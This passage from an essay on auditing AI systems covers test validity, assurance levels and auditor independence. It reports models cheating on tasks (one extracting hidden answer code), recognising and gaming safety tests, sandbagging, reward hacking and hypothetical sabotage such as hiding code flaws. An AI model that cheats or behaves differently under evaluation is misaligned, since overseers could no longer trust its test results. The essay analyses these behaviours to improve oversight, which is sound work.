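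Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the legal question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, and that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain. This is a strong argument for looking at outcomes, since a test of intent is hard to apply to a statistical model.

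*DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) explains that the opinion doesn't have the force of law and that employers can still be liable for unequal outcomes. But the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In July the agency also voted to propose ending the annual workforce report from which Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories (Olson and Savage, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026). New York auditors could still divide one selection rate by another, but the city might have to define the groups itself, and the 0.8 threshold would no longer have a federal agency's backing.

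### Lost jobs and market power

Brundage and colleagues limit their audits to traceable harms, which excludes economy-wide effects. Even an auditor with full access to a developer would probably find no decision that could be reversed to bring back the call-centre jobs. Economists can measure parts of the change, but an auditor can't use those measures to judge a single product.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, because it scores each AI agent separately. Agents attempt real freelance projects, and the score is the share of results judged at least as good as a human professional's.

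An agent could score 40% without putting 40% of freelancers out of work, because clients may not trust an agent that fails on most projects, or freelancers may use it themselves and take on more clients. The score measures how useful the product is, so it would not make sense to fail an agent in an audit for scoring higher than its rivals.

To measure what has happened to jobs, statistics offices and workforce data firms such as Revelio Labs estimate how many people work in an occupation, like call-centre work, and track that number over time.

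Suppose call-centre employment fell by 5% while companies were adopting chatbots. The chatbots might have caused the fall, but so might customers moving to websites and apps that use no AI. Even if economists could attribute the whole 5% to AI, they would still have to divide it among many developers, software vendors and employers.

Developers' usage data could help estimate how many jobs are lost to AI. A developer can estimate how many of its customers' requests involve answering complaints or writing code, and how often the AI does the whole task without a person checking the result. But ten million drafted replies to complaints might mean that employees now work faster or that firms have dismissed them. The developer usually can't tell which, because its customers hold the payroll records.

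Developers know which tasks their products perform, while employers and governments know who has lost a job, so neither side can study the link between AI use and job losses alone. This is a good reason to require disclosure, even though no audit of job losses could end in a pass or fail. A statistics office could collect usage figures by occupation from every large developer, combine them with employment records and publish only the totals. An auditor could check that a developer had counted correctly, as a financial auditor checks a sales figure, without judging whether the number was good for society.

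Developers could object that the figures would reveal their customers' plans. Publishing only totals would partly address this, though less so in an occupation where one developer has most of the business. A more serious problem is that companies might classify the same work differently, so the figures would mean little until someone wrote common definitions.

Concentration of market power also mostly has to be assessed across the whole economy, because a firm's market share depends on its rivals as much as on its own conduct. But some effects can be traced to a particular firm's decisions. American Airlines' choice of how to sort flights in SABRE hurt its competitors, and investigators could examine that choice. In a newer example, from hiring software, Bommasani and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each applicant in their data had applied for every position. Because one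 vendor's algorithms did all the screening, the same people tended to be rejected, and applicants would have had to apply widely to be sure that a human considered them. An auditor could measure this effect for a single vendor, but would miss it by auditing only one employer.

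## When test results count as audit evidence

Audits of very different harms tend to produce a score as evidence. For example, a chatbot refuses 940 of 1,000 ransomware requests, or a hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.85. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model did better on a set of tests that somebody built. Whether a score supports a conclusion depends on what the auditor could see, whether the test measures the claimed property, how many independent trials it contains, and whether the product has changed since the test.

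### What the auditor can see

An auditor with only black-box access cannot tell whether refusals come from the model or from a separate filter. If the developer also supplies a version with the filter switched off, the auditor can send the same requests to both versions. If the full product refuses 99% of them and the bare model refuses 60%, the auditor knows that the product depends heavily on its filter.

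METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, had this kind of access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release (METR, 2026). OpenAI supplied the final model and a version without guardrails, and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. It also let METR read the model's raw *chain of thought*, the working text it produces before answering. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's published summary.

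A chatbot's chain of thought may reveal that it refused a request because it suspected a test, which a count of refusals can't show. But a chatbot's behaviour can also depend on things that never appear in its chain of thought, so finding nothing suspicious there is weaker evidence than finding a plan to deceive.

An auditor with access to the weights can study the model's internal computations, or retrain the model slightly to see whether a hidden ability appears. This helps detect *sandbagging*, which Brundage and colleagues define as deliberate underperformance that keeps a model below a safety threshold.

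Many safety claims are about a company's staff and procedures. If a developer says that nobody can switch off its chatbot's ransomware filter without two signatures, the auditor needs the change records and interviews with engineers, who may describe a shortcut that the records omit. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence about process and evidence about outcomes are each incomplete. Its method combines interviews with an examination of data, models and results, and has been tried on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The paper doesn't try to prove that good processes cause good outcomes, so an auditor who finds every signature in place still has to test the chatbot.

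Some access requires working in the developer's offices. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week arrangement, agreed in November 2026, for Transluce staff to work on site at OpenAI. They assess how well the company's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored.

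Developers have good reasons to limit access, because an auditor could leak trade secrets or lose a copy of the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest on-site work, monitored laptops, and secure test environments that also stop the developer from seeing the auditor's questions. Anthropic and AISI have tried one such environment, though only on small systems outside production. If a developer refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as auditors do in other fields.

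### Whether the test measures what the claim describes

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the property it is supposed to measure, and *ecological validity* if its conditions resemble real use. A test can lack construct validity simply because some of its tasks are broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding test, are broken. If every broken task rejected correct answers, a flawless programmer would score about 70%. A capability test with this fault could make a dangerous model look safe.

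A high score can also mislead if the model cheated on the test. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, and GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR found that its measurement of the model's ability on software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating.

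Suppose a model completes 80 of 100 tasks but cheats on 30 of the 80. Its score is 80% if the cheated tasks count as successes, 50% if they count as failures, and 71% if the auditor leaves them out. An employer who wants honest work would care most about the 50%. Someone worried about hacking might count some of the cheating as evidence of skill.

In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean government institutes jointly tested Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B and also found that small differences in method could affect the results. One such difference is the number of attempts allowed. A model that solves an exercise in 10% of attempts will usually fail if a laboratory allows only one, but it has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

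An audit report therefore has to state the settings as well as the score. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. Otherwise an auditor, or a developer with influence over the auditor, could try several settings and report only the most convenient result.

### Models that recognise a test

The main threat to ecological validity is that models increasingly recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. It didn't necessarily behave differently in those cases, and a model that raises the possibility this often may also raise it during real work. But AISI had very few cases that could show how the model behaves when it doesn't consider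 that it might be in a test.

Chinese models can also recognise when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports on experiments by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, which gave models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising such tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

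*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study for OpenAI, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in comparable real work. In the tests, an AI agent carrying out a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real work, although one might expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test.

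Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, gives OpenAI's figures for one model, GPT-6.1 Sol. The model succeeded 92% of the time when the prompt correctly described the test as a check on whether it respects warnings. That fell to 18% when the prompt described the same test as a check on resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads. A plausible explanation is that the model mistook the real warnings for planted instructions and ignored them.

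These results make it hard to correct for test awareness, because the error can go in either direction. A model may look safer than it is if it guesses the test's purpose correctly, or more dangerous if it guesses wrong, so an auditor can't treat a score as a best case. An auditor could run the same test with several stated purposes and report the range, though a range from 18% to 92% would be a reason to give no verdict.

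Even a vague hint about a test's purpose may be enough to change how some models behave. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative forum post, describes an exercise that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that described the exercise as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the line reveals part of the test's purpose. The percentages come from a single artificial environment, so they are a poor guide to how often either model cheats in general.

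Realistic tests are the obvious remedy. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper from June 2026, proposes having the new model continue anonymised conversations with a recent product. This should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented scenario would, and the mix of topics is closer to real use. However, old conversations can't include uses that people discover only after the new model is released.

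A newer model may also recognise a scenario as a test when an earlier model did not. Brinsa reports that OpenAI has seen more test awareness in each new generation of its models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests as one method among several, alongside monitoring during training and use and adversarial auditing. An auditor who has only fixed-test results should limit the conclusion to behaviour under test conditions.

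### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a test is valid and the chatbot refuses all *n* ransomware requests in it. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the chatbot fails on a proportion *p* of such requests, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

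Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 100 trials produce no failures, an auditor can claim that the failure rate is below about 3%. With 1,000 trials and no failures, the limit falls to about 0.3%. To claim fewer than 1 failure in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, and the same claim needs about 47,000 trials.

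Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may not be reassuring. A product that received a million such requests a week would fail about 100 times. Someone who made 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A skilled attacker would probably do better, because attackers look for the requests most likely to work.

The calculation also assumes that whoever grades the replies catches every failure. If the grader overlooks half of them, the upper limit doubles.

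A bigger problem is that the requests may not be independent. Suppose the 30,000 requests consist of 300 basic requests, each reworded 100 times. If the chatbot treats every rewording of a request alike, the auditor has in effect run only 300 trials. The upper limit is then 1%, which is 100 times the claimed limit.

Rewordings of a request usually duplicate each other only partly. As a rough correction, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 10.9. The 30,000 requests then count as about 2,750 independent ones, and the upper limit is about 1 in 900.

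Test questions often seem to overlap. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors (how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is and how it handles harm that depends on context) explained most of the differences between models. For several benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit each model were enough to estimate its full score, which cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%.

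This suggests that most questions in those benchmarks add little to a comparison between models, so passing thousands of them is weaker evidence than it seems. But ten questions aren't enough for every purpose. They can give a good estimate of a model's overall score and still miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 requests.

The formula also works only if the test requests resemble the ones the product will receive. Suppose the chatbot passes 30,000 independent trials, and then a tenth of its ransomware requests arrive in a form the test didn't include, such as instructions inside an uploaded image. If the chatbot fails on 1% of those, its overall failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit in the audit report.

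### How long a result lasts

A developer can invalidate a test result by changing a filter or adding a tool, even if the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

They recommend that auditors check each part of a company as often as that part tends to change. An auditor might review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, examine each new release or serious incident when it happens, and monitor the product's everyday behaviour automatically. Each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If a condition changed materially, the certification would lapse or drop to a lower grade until the auditor had reviewed the change.

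Requiring a new audit when a system changes would work only if auditors could detect changes and agreed on which ones matter. Detection looks feasible, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their statistical method could reveal when a company had changed the model behind its public interface. But there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should trigger a new audit. Without a rule, a developer could describe a new tool as a minor update and keep its certificate.

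### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, effort and monitoring in a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration and access | What the auditor assumes | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months. Requests to several versions, with filters on or off; chain of thought; a few internal documents about the system | The company's statements are largely true | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
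| 2: moderate | Months at least. Partial access to model internals; samples of logs and training data; computing, incident and decision records; interviews across departments | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
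| 3: high | Several years. Full access to all models and training data; safety-related internal messages; authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; material misstatements; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware suppliers |
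| 4: very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; several independent teams; short-notice inspections | Nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the experts who designed the checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards | Completely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

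In the ransomware case, a level 1 auditor could report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the chatbot helps with attacks. At level 2, the auditor would also repeat some of the developer's own tests and confirm that customers use the version tested. A level 3 auditor would see the developer's decisions about the filter as they were made. At level 4, hardware records would expose a secret copy running without the filter.

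A higher level means more confidence in the conclusion, whatever the conclusion is. An auditor could find at level 3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. The lowest level is much like the "limited assurance" that accountants give, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions wouldn't call such a short engagement an audit.

They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already achievable and expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and protection for trade secrets. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

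### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

A review from October 2025 shows what an audit at about level 1 can achieve. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would autonomously take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code or corrupting its successors' training data, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

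The argument relied on three claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at highly complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is based on public and non-public evidence. METR's staff read the unredacted report, a critical review by another Anthropic team, and samples of test data. They sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions the report's argument depended on, then followed up in writing and in calls. For example, they asked how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

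Several of METR's objections concerned validity. Anthropic had treated Opus 4's vulnerability to tricks such as prompt injection as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that being easy to trick is barely evidence about reliability on complex tasks. METR also thought that the model might reliably complete hour-long software tasks in a very expensive set-up, such as one that took a vote among 1,000 attempts, but did not think this would make it a serious sabotage risk.

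METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" harmful reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

The review also improved Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with the report, and the final version listed 9 and 3, some of them new. METR also checked the redactions and found them justified on balance. This helps outsiders, who otherwise cannot know whether a redacted passage undermines the conclusion.

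METR had more access than level 1 requires, including the unredacted report and interviews with key employees. But level 2 auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and most of METR's evidence came from Anthropic. METR even put its question about whistleblowers to Anthropic. If Anthropic had concealed a bad test result, METR might well not have found out. The review is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's argument followed from its data, but much weaker evidence that the data were complete.

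The conclusion also applied only to models of limited ability, so it could not be extended to much stronger ones. By March 2026, METR was reviewing a new sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) examined two versions of that report and committed to publishing another review if changes in the public version materially affected its opinions. In May, METR (2026) made a similar commitment in its review of Anthropic's argument about models that automate research.

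### Whether the upper levels are any use yet

Critics can fairly object that half of the scale describes audits nobody can perform. Brundage and colleagues call level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible today. Level 4 would require hardware that can prove what it has been running, and inspectors would have to destroy some chips to check for tampering. If a legislature demanded level 3 now, companies would probably get certificates for less rigorous audits.

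The objection matters because lower-level audits are least reliable in the most serious cases. A level 2 auditor can discover that a developer has been careless but has to assume that it is not lying, so a company could pass the audit while hiding a dangerous training run.

Brundage and colleagues reply that they aren't proposing to require the upper levels yet. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and they call for research and trials to make the upper levels practical. Meanwhile, readers of a level 1 report can use the upper levels to see what the auditor did not check.

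This is a good defence of the scale as a set of labels, but it is less convincing as a timetable because the dates depend on investment and cooperation that may not arrive. Transluce's work inside OpenAI is a step towards level 2, but it lasts six weeks and covers one group of internal evaluations, while a level 2 audit would take months and examine the company more broadly. For now, an auditor can't rule out an undisclosed training run, and should turn down any engagement that requires doing so.

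## Who is fit to audit

An auditor needs independence, competence and accountability, and can have two of these without the third. *Independence* means having nothing to lose by reporting bad news. *Competence* means knowing enough about the subject, and about auditing, to tell good evidence from bad. *Accountability* means that someone can inspect the auditor's work and penalise carelessness or dishonesty.

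Suppose three retired malware specialists test the ransomware chatbot at their own expense. They have no ties to the developer and know the subject thoroughly, so they are independent and competent. But nobody reviews their work, they belong to no professional body, and they face no consequences if they quit after one afternoon and declare the chatbot safe. A hospital that relies on their report can't tell whether they tested the chatbot properly.

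### The client chooses the auditor and pays the bill

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who is too strict can lose the client.

The American energy company Enron is the standard warning about auditors who depend on a client's fees. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron because of its risky accounting. They noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year and kept the client. Enron went bankrupt that December. Andersen had skilled accountants, and regulators could take away its licences, but it risked losing large fees if it reported bad news. In 2002 Congress barred auditors of listed companies from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also gave the choice of auditor to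 a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays the auditor.

EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade before Wirecard admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. For several years, EY had accepted documents from Wirecard and a trustee as proof of money in a Singapore bank, without asking the bank itself. Different rules on auditors' fees would not necessarily have prevented this. An AI auditor would make the same basic mistake by accepting log files that the developer's staff had selected, instead of taking them from the system that recorded them.

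Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign the auditors. Groves and colleagues note that governments in other fields sometimes appoint the auditor. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a version of this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. Randomly assigned auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the source of the fee may not explain the whole result. A pollution measurement is also easier to repeat than a judgement about a company's safety culture.

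Another option is to take no fee. METR is funded by donations and refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies. But developers give METR access to their models and let it use them for free, and it could lose both by reporting bad news. Evaluators who work mainly from public evidence have less to lose. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, writes that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten Redwood's existence.

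### Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He wanted outsiders because, although Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

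Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds a technical reason, arguing that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in this idea because it is working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, but the argument fits what investigators found.

Under Amodei's plan, the evaluators may publish their findings. Anthropic may redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving this access to a METR team. The six staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути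 «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. OpenAI kept more control, because METR needed its approval to publish the 2025 report on GPT-5 and the later one on GPT-5.6 Sol.

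### Social capture, redaction and access to people

Krywko put the plan to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University. Both worry about social capture. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo says an evaluator with a badge and a desk goes to the staff drinks on Friday and then finds it hard to criticise people who are almost friends.

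Some of this closeness predates the plan. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if accountants' conflict rules applied. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but it doesn't make the evaluator less friendly to the company. It would probably help to rotate evaluators between companies and have colleagues who have never worked on site review their conclusions.

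METR's published work so far does not look like that of a captured evaluator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also compared the public report with a private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone with inside access could have made that comparison. Still, a report based on the first few weeks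 is little evidence of how evaluators will behave after two years of socialising with the company's staff.

The critics' second objection is to redaction. Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves the right to withhold things has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be a political and commercial question, whatever the rules say. Anthropic has a commercial reason to be careful. According to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), it plans to list on the stock market at a value of more than $2 trillion and is under pressure to reassure investors about safety.

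The first test came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was confidential and could speed up other developers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, a much broader right than the one it announced in October, presumably because the work had begun in August.

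Both sides can find support in this. Anthropic's reason was at least partly commercial, as Edwards predicted, although helping rivals go faster could also be dangerous. But METR disclosed the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning and have to trust METR, which makes its independence more important. An obvious improvement would be to let a second evaluator, or a government body, read the unredacted report and say whether the conclusions follow.

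Chiodo's third point is that auditors mainly need access to people. He says an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. Amodei's plan partly meets this need, because Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. METR held about 15 interviews for its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

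Treating evaluators as employees may skew their results, however. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce varied who the user appeared to be while keeping the task the same, and models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but an embedded evaluator should also test models from an ordinary customer's account.

SE Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor after a bad report, because the supervisor's powers come from law. This objection seems right, and Amodei has moved towards it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for legislation covering both auditing and embedded evaluators.

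### The dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews are useful only if employees can answer honestly without risking their jobs. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 cast doubt on whether they can. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

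Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him a more specific reason. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. A letter from the three fired employees says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also says that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals may have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

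Outsiders can't settle who is right. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something without permission, and a company has to be able to enforce its confidentiality rules. But the effect on other employees is the same either way. An engineer who has read both accounts knows that a colleague lost his job after talking to METR, but not which conversations would be safe, so the sensible course is to say as little as possible.

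An auditor should get the rules for staff interviews in writing before the first one. The company could list the few subjects that need approval, allow staff to discuss everything else, and promise not to punish anyone for an honest answer. Staff should also be able to reach the auditor without their managers knowing. If the company refuses, the auditor should treat the interviews as weak evidence and say so in the report.

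### Too few auditors, and two kinds of expertise

Chiodo wants an audit team to include every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit the missing role's work. People with those skills can usually earn far more working for a developer. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which covered essentially one question, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for a little over 11 weeks.

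Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Accenture's specialist AI business will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. This could ease the shortage, but it brings back the problem of payment. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology.

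Accounting-style firms and technical evaluators each have part of the expertise needed for an audit. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and supporting evidence, and have spent decades developing rules on independence and quality. Her firm sells AI assurance, but she accepts that technical evaluators know more about how models behave and how people attack them, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

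Buck would instead divide the work between people who generate facts, for instance by trying to break into a company's network, and people who analyse what all the facts imply about risk. Buck thinks the two jobs probably need different skills, sees little reason for one organisation to do both, and finds it odd that proposals such as Brundage and colleagues' combine them.

This division of labour is sensible, but the analyst still has to understand the tests. An accountant might well have missed METR's point that an easily tricked model may still be good at complex tasks, and a machine-learning researcher might not think to confirm a bank balance with the bank. A mixed team with one leader who answers for the conclusion seems better than leaving audits to either profession alone. Groves and colleagues recommend certifying people in separate specialisms, which would suit such teams, although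 their interviewees disagreed about who should do the certifying.

### The minimum rules

Proposals for AI auditors differ in detail, but most share a core of rules:

- The auditor has no equity in the company and did not design the controls under review.
- The auditor discloses funding, commercial relationships and personal ties before starting.
- The team has the skills for everything it judges.
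- The auditor gets enough documents, systems and staff time to support the conclusion.
- The company cannot block or soften a finding, and the auditor discloses any redaction that matters to it.
- The report states the criteria, methods, scope and limits.
- Someone outside the team reviews the quality of the work.

Desai points out that the White House accord of September 2026 doesn't say who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Official bodies have started to fill the gap. ISO/IEC 42006 covers bodies that certify AI management systems, and California plans a register of auditors. But these rules do little for accountability without a supervisor who can punish auditors for breaking them.

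The list has no rule on who pays for audits because the proposals differ. Commercial firms would keep charging the companies they audit and disclose the relationship, while METR takes no payment from the companies it audits. Donations may be enough to fund six people at one developer, but probably not yearly audits of the whole industry.

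## Standards from official bodies

Governments and standards bodies have published many documents on AI, but few would help an auditor decide whether the ransomware chatbot passes. In July 2026 the main international committee had 44 published standards and 48 in preparation, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The committee belongs to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), so its documents are labelled ISO/IEC.

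An auditor needs to know four things about any standard: whether it sets criteria, a procedure or rules for auditors; which harms it covers; whether anyone has to use it; and what the auditor would still have to invent.

### A certified company with an untested model

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a criteria standard that applies to an organisation rather than to its models. ISO describes it as the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to control its AI. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can adopt it, but ISO can't make anyone do so. It covers whatever harms the company identifies in its own risk assessment.

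A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body. *ISO 42001 explained*, by the certification body DQS, describes a two-stage audit followed by periodic checks. Broadly, the auditors first read the company's documents and then find out whether staff follow them.

Suppose the chatbot's developer applies for a certificate. Its risk register includes the risk that the chatbot will help with cyberattacks. Its policy makes the head of safety responsible for that risk and requires staff to test each release on 50 requests for such help, with a target of 90% refusals. The records show that the latest release refused 47 of the 50, the head of safety signed the result, and senior managers discussed it. The auditors interview the people involved, find that the records match the policy, and recommend a certificate.

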